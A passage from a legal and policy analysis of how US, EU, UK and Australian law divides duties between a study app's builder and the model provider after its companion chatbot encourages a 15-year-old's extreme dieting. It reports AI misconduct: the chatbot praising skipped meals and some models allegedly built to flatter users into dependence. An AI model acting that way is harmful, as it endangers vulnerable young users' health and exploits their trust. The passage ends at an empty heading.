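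Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, told Transformer that he hadn't seen a model bill. He said Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when working with lawmakers on individual provisions. Google didn't answer Transformer's questions about the exemptions or its role in the drafting.

#### The case for and against the exemptions

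Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance argued that weak laws could be worse than they look, because legislators would think they had fixed the problem. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, another advocacy group, was concerned that attorneys general might lack the staff and money to enforce the laws alone. That concern is serious for a small study app, because a state with limited resources would probably pursue a famous chatbot first, and the family of the 15-year-old couldn't sue under the act itself.

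Businesses have long argued that allowing private suits encourages excessive or frivolous litigation. This concern is fair when a law awards a fixed sum for every missed notice, as SB 243 can, but less persuasive against SB 1119, which requires actual harm.

Bagchi also argued that even Hawaii's "reasonable certainty" rule could lead companies to check ages or collect too much information about users. Hawaii's legislators shared some of that concern and warned in their act against mandatory collection of identity documents. Washington's rule for chatbots directed to minors partly addresses the problem, because the builder of a study app can know its audience without knowing any user's birth date.

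Neither concern justifies exempting a companion chatbot just because it shares an app with other features. The exemption makes more sense for a small feature, such as a search box that answers in full sentences, where hourly warnings might be a nuisance.

#### Bargaining in California

Companies also influenced California's stricter law. Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* described a rush of lobbying in 2025 over SB 243 and a tougher bill that the governor later vetoed. Early in 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure on chatbots. They dropped it after child-safety and other groups criticised the measure and the decision to bypass the legislature. SB 1119 still built on the measure's framework. OpenAI therefore helped design a system that regulates ChatGPT directly but probably gives OpenAI no duties when another company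 builds a companion on its model.

The bill became milder over the summer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a July version that included annual audits, punitive damages and researcher access to audit data. Trade associations called the bill too prescriptive, and the American Innovators Network argued that it would burden start-ups disproportionately. The final version has audits every two years and temporarily exempts smaller companies. It does not list punitive damages among its remedies or provide for researcher access.

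One change would directly affect the study app. The July version required an operator to alert a parent with a linked account within 12 hours if a child faced a substantial risk of harm, including foreseeable physical harm. Weeks of extreme dieting could have met that test. The final version requires action only for a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, and lets the operator offer a direct connection to a crisis line instead of telling a parent. The narrower rule protects teenagers' privacy and should produce fewer false alarms, but under it this 15-year-old's parents might have heard nothing before the hospital stay.

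#### Colorado's narrower exemption

Colorado started from the template but ended with much heavier penalties. Healthier Colorado (2026), a health advocacy group that supported the law, put the penalties at $20,000 per violation with no overall limit. The April version of the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026) had no shield for model developers and no general exemption for features of other apps.

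The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026) then proposed a limited exemption. A feature of another app would qualify only if its design didn't simulate emotional companionship or encourage emotional dependence, and if it wasn't part of a social media platform. The study app's companion tab could not qualify, though a search box could.

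## Children's privacy and consumer protection law in the United States

Many duties in the state chatbot laws don't begin until 2027, but two older kinds of law already apply to chatbot apps. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which Congress passed in 1998, controls how companies collect data from children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission Act and similar state laws ban unfair or deceptive business practices, whatever the customer's age. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces both federal laws, and families can't sue under either.

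### Who is responsible for a child's data

COPPA also places its duties on an "operator", but its definition depends on the handling of personal information rather than on who offers a chatbot. The eCFR's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)*, the FTC rule that implements the act, defines an operator as someone who runs a commercial website or online service and collects or keeps personal information about its users. A company is also an operator if a service provider collects the information for it, or if it benefits from letting an outsider collect the information directly from users. An app builder therefore can't avoid COPPA by leaving all the data with a supplier.

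The rule applies to operators of services directed to children and to any other operator with actual knowledge that it is collecting personal information from a child. To decide whether a service is directed to children, the FTC considers factors such as its subject matter, characters, advertising and actual audience. It can treat part of a service as child-directed, so the study app's companion and homework tabs could be classified differently.

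A supplier has its own duties under COPPA if it collects personal information *directly* from users of another company's child-directed service and actually knows that it is doing so. A model provider can contest both conditions. It may process a system prompt about helping nine-year-olds with maths without any employee reading it, and it is unclear whether that counts as knowledge. In many apps, the child's message also goes through the builder's servers before reaching the model, so the provider can argue that it collects the text from the builder, not the child.

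This division of duties comes from an earlier dispute about plug-ins, pieces of outside software that add features such as social networking to a website or app. When the FTC proposed the change, it acknowledged that a child-directed service usually has no control over the information a plug-in collects, or even access to it. It still wanted the service to be responsible, because the service benefits from the plug-in. The Center for Digital Democracy and other children's privacy advocates supported that part but objected to making plug-in suppliers liable only if the suppliers knew, or had reason to know, that they were dealing with a child-directed service. The current rule is even more lenient toward suppliers because it requires actual knowledge.

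#### Consent for disclosure and AI training

The FTC amended the rule in April 2025 and gave companies until April 22, 2026, to comply with most of the changes. Operators already had to get a parent's consent before collecting a child's personal information. They must now get separate consent before disclosing it to a third party, unless the disclosure is integral to the service.

The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), which explains the amendments to the rule, treats a disclosure as integral if it is necessary to provide the product the consumer is asking for. Sending a child's question to another company's model is probably integral, because the chatbot can't answer without it. Disclosing the same question to train an AI model is not integral, according to the FTC, and requires separate consent. The agency put this in its explanation and not in the rule itself, so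 a court could give it less weight.

A model provider might not count as a third party if it uses the data only to support the app's internal operations. If it does count as one, the builder's online privacy notice must name it. Parents of younger children could then learn whose model the app uses, which they might not otherwise discover.

Before sharing children's data, the builder must also get written assurances that the recipient will protect the data's confidentiality, security and integrity. The FTC accepts a supplier's standard terms as a written assurance, so a small builder can meet this requirement without negotiating. The assurance doesn't cover the safety of the model's answers.

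The amended rule bars companies from keeping children's data indefinitely. This protects privacy but can also lead companies to delete records that investigators would need to replay a harmful conversation. A builder can reduce this conflict by listing safety investigations among its purposes for keeping data and setting a deletion date.

kidSAFE, which runs an FTC-approved compliance programme, objected that the new security requirements could push small companies over the edge financially or lead them to ignore their child users. The FTC replied that kidSAFE had given no evidence, and that the safeguards a company needs depend partly on its size. The worry about ignoring children is still reasonable, because a general-audience app has COPPA duties only once its operator knows that a user is under 13.

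### Apitor and its supplier's code

Apitor, a Chinese company, sells programmable robot toys for children aged 6 to 14. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025), Android users had to turn on location sharing to control the robot from Apitor's app. The app contained JPush, a ready-made software package from another Chinese company, Jiguang. Once location sharing was on, the app sent the phone's precise location to JPush's servers in the background. Apitor didn't tell parents or ask for their consent.

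Jiguang collected the data, and its privacy policy allowed it to use the data for advertising and share it with others. But the government sued only Apitor. The FTC's consumer protection director said that companies providing online services to children must notify parents and get their consent "even if the data is collected by a third party".

Apitor settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) required it to delete the data unless it notified parents and got their consent. Apitor must also make sure that any outside software it uses complies with COPPA. The order imposed a $500,000 penalty but suspended it because Apitor couldn't pay.

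Because the Apitor case ended in a settlement, it shows how the FTC reads its rule but doesn't bind other courts. The FTC's reading would clearly apply to an app builder that let a model provider collect young children's data without their parents' consent, because the builder, like Apitor, would have chosen the supplier and known that the app was for children.

The comparison works less well for harmful advice. Apitor could have learned about the location tracking by reading Jiguang's published privacy policy. A builder can read a model provider's terms on storage and training just as easily, but it cannot learn from any document how the model will answer a particular child's questions about food after several weeks of conversation.

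### Why COPPA doesn't protect the 15-year-old

The teenager in the running example is too old to be covered by COPPA. The table compares her position with that of a 12-year-old, assuming the app is directed to children or the builder knows the user's age.

| Issue | User aged 12 | User aged 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting personal information | Builder needs a parent's consent | No COPPA duty |
| Third-party model provider | Builder must name it in the online notice | No COPPA duty |
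| Disclosing chats for AI training | Builder needs separate consent from a parent | No COPPA duty |
| Deleting the child's data | Builder must do so if a parent asks | No COPPA duty |
| Encouraging extreme dieting | Not covered | Not covered |

As the last row shows, the main problem would have remained even if the user had been younger. COPPA might have given a 12-year-old's parent a chance to notice the companion tab before consenting. But a builder could get every consent, protect the data perfectly and still offer a chatbot that praised a user for skipping dinner.

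Age signals could make COPPA's age limit easier to apply. The FTC noted that age information from a reliable outside platform doesn't count as personal information collected from the child. A builder can therefore use an app store's signal to identify users under 13 without first asking a parent. In the running example, the signal would have confirmed that COPPA didn't apply.

### Unfair and deceptive practices

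The FTC Act's ban on unfair or deceptive practices covers 15-year-olds. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

The FTC could bring a case against the study app's builder for deception or unfairness. If the builder advertised the companion as safe for students without testing it, the FTC could call the advertisement deceptive. An unfairness case wouldn't require a false statement. A hospital stay is a substantial injury, and a teenager can't reasonably avoid the effects of a system prompt she can't see. In the invented replay results, telling the model the user's age and adding teen-safety instructions reduced the share of harmful answers from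 59% to 24%, so the builder would struggle to argue that prevention was too costly.

Even a strong legal case against an app builder may lead to limited remedies. The FTC can seek civil penalties for violations of the COPPA rule, but generally not for a company's first violation of the FTC Act's broader ban on unfair or deceptive practices. It could still order the builder to change the app, and could seek penalties if the builder later violated that order.

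The FTC would have a harder case against the model provider, because the provider made no promises to the teenager and probably never appeared in the app's advertising. The agency would need to show that the provider's own conduct was unfair or deceptive, or that the provider gave the builder the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive others. Under the second theory, a supplier can be liable for a deceptive tool or sales document even if only its customers deal with the public.

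#### The rise and fall of the Rytr order

The FTC applied this theory to Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant. In September 2024, it accused the company of offering a feature that could generate unlimited customer reviews from brief, generic input. According to Broadband Breakfast, the FTC alleged that the feature's "likely only use" was to help subscribers post large numbers of fake reviews. The agency said that Rytr had given its subscribers the means to deceive people, and that offering the feature was itself unfair.

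Rytr settled without admitting liability. According to Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order* (2025), the resulting order banned it from offering any AI product that could generate consumer reviews or testimonials, although the company hadn't posted any reviews itself. Two of the five FTC commissioners, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, had voted against the case, according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*. Ferguson later became chairman.

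In December 2025 the FTC reopened the Rytr case and cancelled its order. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the agency's first action under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which required it to review old orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC also gave legal reasons. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*, the complaint had not alleged that Rytr made deceptive statements, that its tool was inherently deceptive, or that Rytr knew or had reason to know of deceptive use.

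The FTC argued that banning every product with a conceivable illegal use would prohibit "an infinite variety of innocent and productive conduct", according to Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026). This argument is strong for general tools but less persuasive for a feature built to produce customer reviews for people who may never have been customers. However, a business could also use such a feature to draft a review from a real customer's notes.

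A general AI model has far more honest uses than Rytr's review feature did, so its provider should find it even easier to defend itself under this reasoning. The theory also fits the study app poorly, because encouraging a teenager to skip dinner is dangerous but not necessarily deceptive. The FTC would have to identify a deception by the builder, such as a false safety claim, and show that supplying the model helped bring it about.

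The provider could still become liable if it learns how an app is being used. Frankfurt Kurnit's *No More Rytr's Block* describes the FTC's present test as whether a business "knows, or has reason to know" that customers will use its product unlawfully. Suppose a parent sent the provider screenshots of the conversations along with the app's advertisement promising a safe companion for teenagers. If the provider then did nothing, it could no longer claim that it had unknowingly supplied a neutral tool. But like the providers' own policies, this test gives a company some reason not to ask what its customers are doing.

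In both Apitor and Rytr, the FTC's decisions placed responsibility on the company closer to the public, which for a chatbot app is usually the builder. The FTC held Apitor responsible for code it had taken from a supplier, and later declined to hold Rytr responsible for what its customers might do with its tool.

### The FTC's chatbot inquiries

In September 2025, the FTC (2025) ordered seven companies (Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI) to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. It asked how they make money from engagement, approve characters, limit harm to children, enforce age restrictions and share data from conversations. The commissioners voted 3–0 to issue the orders, using a power that lets the agency conduct broad studies without a specific law enforcement purpose.

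Most of these companies train the models behind their own chatbots. Snap is the closest to an app builder, because its My AI chatbot runs on other companies' models. But the FTC's list of topics did not include what model providers require of businesses that pay to use their models, or what those businesses tell the providers about their users' ages. Even a thorough inquiry might therefore reveal little about responsibility for the study app.

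The FTC has apparently not published the findings of its 2025 study. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reported that the agency confirmed a separate investigation on September 30, 2026. The FTC had opened it that summer to examine the risks that AI companies' technology poses to consumers. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) described it as a broad inquiry into the safety of AI systems. It could examine model providers more directly than the 2025 study, but the FTC has not presented it as an investigation into harm to minors.

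### Snapchat's My AI

My AI is the best-known example of a chatbot for teenagers built on other companies' models. In January 2025 the FTC announced that it had referred a complaint about the chatbot to the Department of Justice, alleging risks and harm to young users. A referral is a request that the department consider suing, not a finding of guilt. Ferguson, who was about to become FTC chairman, opposed the referral.

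Utah sued Snap in June 2025 under the state's consumer protection and privacy laws, partly over its chatbot, My AI. The state did not sue OpenAI or Google, whose models Snap had used for My AI. In its announcement, the FTC also accused only Snap.

Both choices are understandable. Snap put the chatbot in front of teenagers, knew far more about their ages than the model providers did, and decided how to present the chatbot. Suing one company also means the government doesn't have to argue over whether the model or the app caused each bad answer. But it leaves open whether the model providers had legal duties of their own, and Snap can afford a much better legal defense than the builder of a small study app can.

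### State lawsuits against OpenAI

State attorneys general have sued a model provider, OpenAI, but over its own chatbot. On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced separate lawsuits against the company. These eight suits rely on state consumer protection laws, according to Phillips (2026) in *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*. Florida had sued OpenAI in June.

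According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims about ChatGPT. In their complaints, the states criticise the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings and point to dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide. They also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent and designed some models to flatter users and make them dependent. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true.

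States had recently used similar arguments successfully against Meta, which agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Illinois Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that states have also found potential consumer protection violations at Character.AI.

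Idaho and Nebraska brought these cases even though their own chatbot laws include protections for model developers. Those protections apply when another company offers the chatbot to the public, but OpenAI offers ChatGPT itself. Older consumer laws also let the states challenge advertising and data collection that their chatbot laws barely address.

The same approach would be harder to use against the provider of the study app's model. A parent who never knew whose model the app used can't have relied on that company's public safety claims, but the app's builder might have. If a provider told app companies without good evidence that its model was safe for teenagers, a state could accuse the provider itself of deception, and the cancelled Rytr order would be little defence. Providers can reduce that risk by testing their models properly before making such claims, or by making more limited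 claims.

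## How European, British and Australian law divides the duties

US law places most duties on the company that offers a chatbot to the public. The European Union also places duties on the company that trained the model, and its new product liability rules can make both companies pay for an injury. Britain and Australia mainly regulate the online service that the child uses. An American builder that offers its study app to teenagers in Dublin, Leeds and Sydney is subject to all three systems.

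### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, calls both companies "providers". The company that trains a foundation model is the provider of a "general-purpose AI model", while the study app's builder is the provider of an "AI system", meaning a product that uses the model.

The model provider mainly owes the builder information. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must describe the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses, the technical requirements for building on it, and the type and origin of its training data. This information must help the builder understand what the model can and can't do. The provider must offer it without being asked and keep it up to date.

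If the provider knew that its model often missed signs of an eating disorder, the builder could argue that the provider should have disclosed this limitation. But the Commission's list doesn't specifically mention children or long conversations, and a provider that never ran the relevant tests would have no results to disclose.

Providers of the most powerful models have further duties. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider of such a model must test it, reduce risks that could affect the EU as a whole, including risks to public health, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI. These duties are the act's best means of making a provider consider how its model treats teenagers across hundreds of apps. To report the 15-year-old's hospital stay, however, the provider would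 first have to learn of it, and the builder might never mention it.

Makers of open-source models are exempt from the duty to inform builders if they release the models on sufficiently open terms and the models don't pose systemic risk. A builder that downloads such a model may therefore have to find its weaknesses without the maker's help.

#### When a builder becomes a model provider

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a builder that fine-tunes a model becomes a model provider only if the extra training uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. Writing a system prompt doesn't make a builder a model provider.

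Few builders will come close to this threshold. In an invented example, a provider trains its model on 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If each token takes the same amount of computing, a builder would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens to cross the threshold. A set of 20,000 sample conversations, each 500 tokens long, contains 10 million tokens, or one 500,000th of that amount. Even a builder that crossed the threshold would only have to document its own changes.

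The threshold measures the size of a change, which is a poor guide to its danger to a child. When Arif and colleagues wanted a model to play a child, they didn't need a large training run to stop it from refusing. The Commission replies that a low threshold would burden thousands of companies that make harmless adjustments. That is a fair reason not to treat every builder as a model provider, especially since the builder remains responsible for its own app. But the threshold leaves a gap if the builder passes a model with weakened safeguards to other companies, because they may receive no documentation of the change.

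#### The ban on exploiting a child's age

Since February 2025, the act has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, if this materially distorts their behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) apply the ban to exploitation of anyone under 18. A company can break the ban without intending to, because the effect on the child is enough. The guidelines' examples include systems that imitate human emotions in a way that fosters unhealthy attachment in children, and addictive design that may contribute to eating disorders.

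In the study-app case, the hospital stay is clearly significant harm, and weeks of encouragement probably changed how the teenager ate. It would be harder to show that the companion exploited her *age*. The builder gave it the same instructions for every user, and the guidelines distinguish exploitative design from legitimate efforts to keep people engaged. A regulator could respond that a study app's users are mostly teenagers, so the builder designed the companion for them.

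If the companion would have encouraged an adult in the same way, the act's separate ban on manipulation might fit better. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists chatbots that promote self-harm as an example of banned manipulation in *Prohibited practices*. But the ban applies only to subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and an instruction to be supportive may not qualify.

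Under the guidelines, each company should take the measures it is best placed to take, given its role and control. Builders shouldn't bypass a provider's safeguards. Providers should guard against foreseeable harm, forbid banned uses in their terms, and act if they learn of misuse. The study app's provider could object that the ban covers AI *systems* and it supplied only a model. But the guidelines also cover general-purpose systems that other companies build into their products, which weakens this objection. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

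Violating either ban can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. If the study app's builder had a turnover of €1 million (an invented figure), it would face a fine of at most €70,000, far less than the penalties possible in California.

#### What the 2026 amendments changed

The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, after delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The final version, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postpones the rules for "high-risk" AI. They will apply to a list of sensitive uses from December 2, 2027, and to AI in certain regulated products, which can include toys, from August 2, 2028.

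The high-risk list includes some AI that schools use to assess students, but not companion chatbots. When a high-risk app uses another company's model, the app builder and the model provider will have to agree in writing on what information, technical access and other help the provider will give. The amendments also allow fines for breaking this rule. A builder whose app marks essays for schools may therefore have a stronger claim to the provider's help than one who makes a companion chatbot for teenagers.

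The amendments also ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. These bans apply from December 2, 2026. They divide responsibility more precisely than the older bans. A company that puts a system on the market violates them if the system is meant to produce such material, or if it foreseeably does so and lacks reasonable safeguards. A business that merely uses the system violates them only if it uses it to produce such material. The act has no equally clear rule on who must stop a chatbot from encouraging an eating disorder.

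Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* points out that the amendments didn't delay the existing bans or the duties of model providers. The Commission has been able to fine model providers since August 2, 2026, though providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Since August 2026, builders have also had to make sure users know they are talking to AI.

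Supervision is divided much as control over the technology is. If one company or group makes both the model and the app, the AI Office generally supervises both. If separate companies make them, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the app. The national authority investigating the study app could ask the AI Office to obtain information from the provider. This is slower than asking the provider directly but better than relying on the builder's copy of the information.

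#### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms open to minors to protect their privacy, safety and security. It probably doesn't apply to the study companion, because the DSA defines an online platform as a service that spreads its users' content to the public, and the companion replies only to the person using it. Most small companies are also exempt from the platform rules.

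Under the DSA, app stores are platforms, and the largest must assess and reduce risks to minors. That could require Apple or Google to examine how their stores rate and promote companion apps. When a very large platform or search engine contains a chatbot, its DSA risk assessment is the starting point for examining the chatbot under the 2026 amendments.

Neither the AI Act nor the DSA sets out a scheme for compensating an injured teenager, which is a serious weakness for her. Their defenders can reply that these laws are meant to prevent harm and that the EU deals with compensation separately.

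### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

Directive 2024/2853 makes companies liable for injuries from defective products even if nobody proves they were careless. Its definition of a product includes software, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. Covington (2025) notes that this brings AI within the rules.

EU countries must write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the directive applies to products placed on the market after December 8, a date the EU corrected by one day. Apps placed on the market earlier generally stay under the older rules, although a substantially updated app may count as a new product.

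By August 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished adopting the directive. Twelve countries had draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. A family normally can't rely on a directive against a private company until its country has adopted it, so the same claim could be easier to bring in Hungary than in Spain. Northern Ireland must also adopt the directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*, but the rest of the UK need not.

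The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised damage to psychological health. A diagnosed eating disorder should therefore count even if the teenager never needed hospital treatment, but ordinary distress wouldn't. National law sets how much a court can award for pain and suffering, so awards for the same injury will still differ between countries.

#### Claims against both companies

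Article 8 of the directive lets an injured person claim from the maker of the finished product and from the maker of a defective component that made the product defective. The study app is the finished product, and the model is very probably a component, because the definition includes software and digital services that a product needs to work. Under Article 12, companies liable for the same damage can be jointly and severally liable, so the family could collect the full award from either company.

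Article 11 gives the provider, as the maker of a component, a defence if it proves that the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product or to instructions from the product's maker. The provider would blame the app's design, since harmful answers in the invented replay were far more common with the builder's prompt. The family would answer that the model was already defective when it encouraged extreme dieting in 9% of replays without that prompt, especially since another provider's model did so in only 3%.

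The two companies could then dispute how to share the cost. Under the directive, a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product can't recover its losses from that company if the manufacturer waived that right in their contract. This rule protects small suppliers from large customers, so it doesn't help the study app's builder, which is a small customer of a large supplier. It could protect a start-up that sold a companion's persona and filters to a big social network.

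The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that a provider releases outside any commercial activity. The family would then have to claim from the company that built the software into a commercial app.

#### Disclosure and presumptions of defect

The directive also makes the technical evidence easier to obtain. Once the family has shown that its claim is plausible, the court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. Reed Smith explains that the court can also, where appropriate, require the company to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable form. The builder might have to organise its system prompts, filter settings and chat logs by date instead of handing over millions of unsorted records.

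If a company fails to disclose evidence as ordered, the court presumes that its product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the family shows that they are at least likely. The company may try to rebut the presumption. Finland's and Sweden's proposals use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could help families there but may conflict with the directive.

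These presumptions suit chatbot cases because even a careful replay leaves some doubt about what caused a particular answer, and the family shouldn't lose its case because of that doubt alone. But the rules can't restore logs that the provider deleted after 30 days.

In most countries, companies can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. Finland will continue to exclude this defence. The study app's builder would struggle to use it anywhere, because researchers already test chatbots with simulated teenagers who have eating disorders.

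#### Is bad advice a defective product?

The hardest legal question is whether the directive covers what a chatbot tells someone. Verfassungsblog's *Chatbots, Teens, and the Lure of AI Sirens* (2025) discusses an earlier case, KRONE-Verlag, in which a newspaper reader was hurt after following inaccurate health advice. The Court of Justice held that the advice was not a product, although the printed newspaper was. A chatbot company could argue that its answers are also information rather than a product.

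The family could reply that its complaint is about design. The builder told the companion never to lecture, didn't check ages and installed filters that missed dieting. The companion also wrote each answer for this teenager, unlike a newspaper, which prints the same article for every reader. This reply is persuasive, but national courts may disagree about it for years before the Court of Justice rules.

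### Which chatbots the UK's Online Safety Act misses

The UK passed its Online Safety Act in 2023 with social media and search engines mainly in mind. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that the act covers services that let users share content with each other, services that search more than one website or database, and services that publish pornography. A chatbot falls outside the act if it talks only to its own user, doesn't search multiple sources and can't generate pornographic content.

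The study app's companion probably falls outside the act, but a small change elsewhere in the app could alter that. If the homework tab searched several websites for answers, the app might count as a search service, which has duties under the act to protect children from content that encourages eating disorders. Idaho's law creates a similar oddity.

The act also places the duties for each service on a single company. Section 226 treats the provider of a user-to-user service as the entity that controls who can use it, "and that entity alone". For the study app, that is the builder. For a search service, the responsible company is the one that controls the search engine's operations. If the builder used a search tool run by the model provider, the model provider might have duties because it runs the search tool, not because it supplies the model.

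#### What has happened since the Grok scandal

The gap became a political problem after people used Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to create child sexual abuse material and sexualised images of real people. According to Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*, Ofcom could investigate X as a social network but acknowledged that it lacked sufficient powers to act against Grok's image tool.

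On February 16, 2026, the UK government announced that it would amend the Crime and Policing Bill to bring chatbot providers under the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content (Lewis Silkin, *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks*, 2026). DLA Piper (2026) reported that the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill made further amendments to the act. The resulting laws let ministers extend the act through secondary legislation, which is quicker than passing a new act. A consultation on children's online safety closed on May 26, and the government promised to act quickly on its findings.

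For the 15-year-old, the wording of the new rules matters more than how quickly they arrive. Content that encourages a teenager to diet is usually harmful but not illegal, so duties limited to illegal content could fail to cover the companion. Rules for "chatbot providers" could also leave out a company that only supplies the model.

Lauro Fava, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *‘Tailored rules’ for AI chatbots ‘would add to Online Safety Act complexity’*, argued that chatbots would probably need tailored rules, which would complicate an Act he considered too prescriptive already. This is a reasonable worry for a small builder, but the current law is complicated too, since the builder's duties may depend on how many websites its homework tab searches. A direct rule for companion chatbots might be easier to follow.

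The UK's Children's Code protects the data of users under 18, while COPPA in the United States covers only children under 13. But the code governs how companies use children's data, so it addresses dangerous advice only indirectly.

### Australia's codes for companion chatbots

Australia regulates companion chatbots more directly. Industry groups draft codes for different types of online service. The national online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, registers and enforces these codes and can also write binding standards. Codes on age-restricted material took full effect in March 2026 and cover app stores and generative AI, including companion chatbots, according to eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*.

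In a statement published by Medianet (2026), Commissioner Julie Inman Grant said companion chatbots must either prevent age-inappropriate content or use suitable age checks. They must also provide crisis and mental health information. A company that disobeys a direction to comply can face a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

Bird & Bird's *Digital Duty of Care* explains that a service with a companion chatbot feature needs a separate risk assessment for it, covering harmful content such as self-harm material. This would apply to the study app's builder even though the companion is only one tab. Encouraging a teenager to starve herself arguably counts as harmful content of this kind, though praise for a single skipped dinner might not. Because the builder never checked the user's age, it would have had to prevent restricted content for everyone.

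#### Do the rules bind model suppliers?

The companion duties apply to the service that offers the chatbot, so they do not clearly cover a company that only rents a model to the study app. That company would still have these duties for any companion chatbot it offers itself.

An Australian standard from 2024 has a category for platforms that let people download AI models. But it deals with the worst material, such as child sexual abuse and pro-terror content, and wouldn't require a download site to check how a model talks to teenagers about food. Extending it to eating disorders would be difficult, because the site's operator can't see what builders do with a model after they download it.

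#### A regulator that looks for systemic failures

eSafety's *Age restricted Material Codes fact sheet* (2026) explains that the codes target systemic safety failures and not individual incidents. It also says that companies may choose their own age checks and needn't use government ID. A parent could find both points frustrating. The regulator may not pursue a case about one child, and a builder might choose a check that teenagers can easily pass.

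The flexible approach to age checks protects privacy. A regulator can't investigate every bad conversation, but the study-app case could still qualify as systemic because the builder sent the same instruction to every user and had no filter for dieting. One teenager's injury could therefore reveal a danger to every user.

### Who owes what to the 15-year-old

The table assumes that the study app is available in each place and that the current rules apply to it.

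| Law | App builder | Model provider | App store | What the family can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Must not exploit her age; must make clear that the companion is AI | Must inform the builder about the model; must manage systemic risks if the model is powerful enough | No specific duty | Complain to a regulator |
| EU Digital Services Act | Probably nothing | Nothing for this app | Must protect minors on the store; largest stores must assess risks | Complain to a regulator |
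| EU Product Liability Directive | Compensation if the app was defective | Compensation if a defective model made the app defective | Compensation only in limited cases | Sue either company or both |
| UK Online Safety Act | Probably nothing, unless the app has search or sharing features | Nothing, unless it controls the app's search | Nothing for the conversations | Ask Ofcom to act if the app is covered |
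| Australian codes | Must keep restricted content from children, assess the companion's risks and provide crisis information | Probably nothing for this app | Has its own duties under the codes | Complain to eSafety |

A breach of the AI Act could also help the family sue under the EU's Product Liability Directive. Under the directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. If a regulator found that the companion had exploited the teenager's age, the family could argue that the AI Act's ban on such exploitation is one of these requirements. No court has yet decided whether it is. If a court agreed, the builder would have to disprove the defect, though the family would still need to show that the defect caused the teenager's injury. The regulator's investigation would not compensate the family,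 but it could make their lawsuit much easier to win.

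## Suing the app builder and the model provider in US courts

In the United States, a family seeking compensation relies mainly on tort law, the rules on private injury claims. These rules vary by state, and judges have developed most of them case by case. Idaho's chatbot act bars families from suing under the act itself, but even it leaves tort claims available.

The family of the 15-year-old could sue the app builder, the model provider or both. Suing both has a practical advantage, because the two companies hold different records and each would have to hand over relevant evidence before trial. The family's lawyer should also tell both companies early to keep their logs, since the provider may otherwise delete its copy within 30 days.

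### What the family must prove

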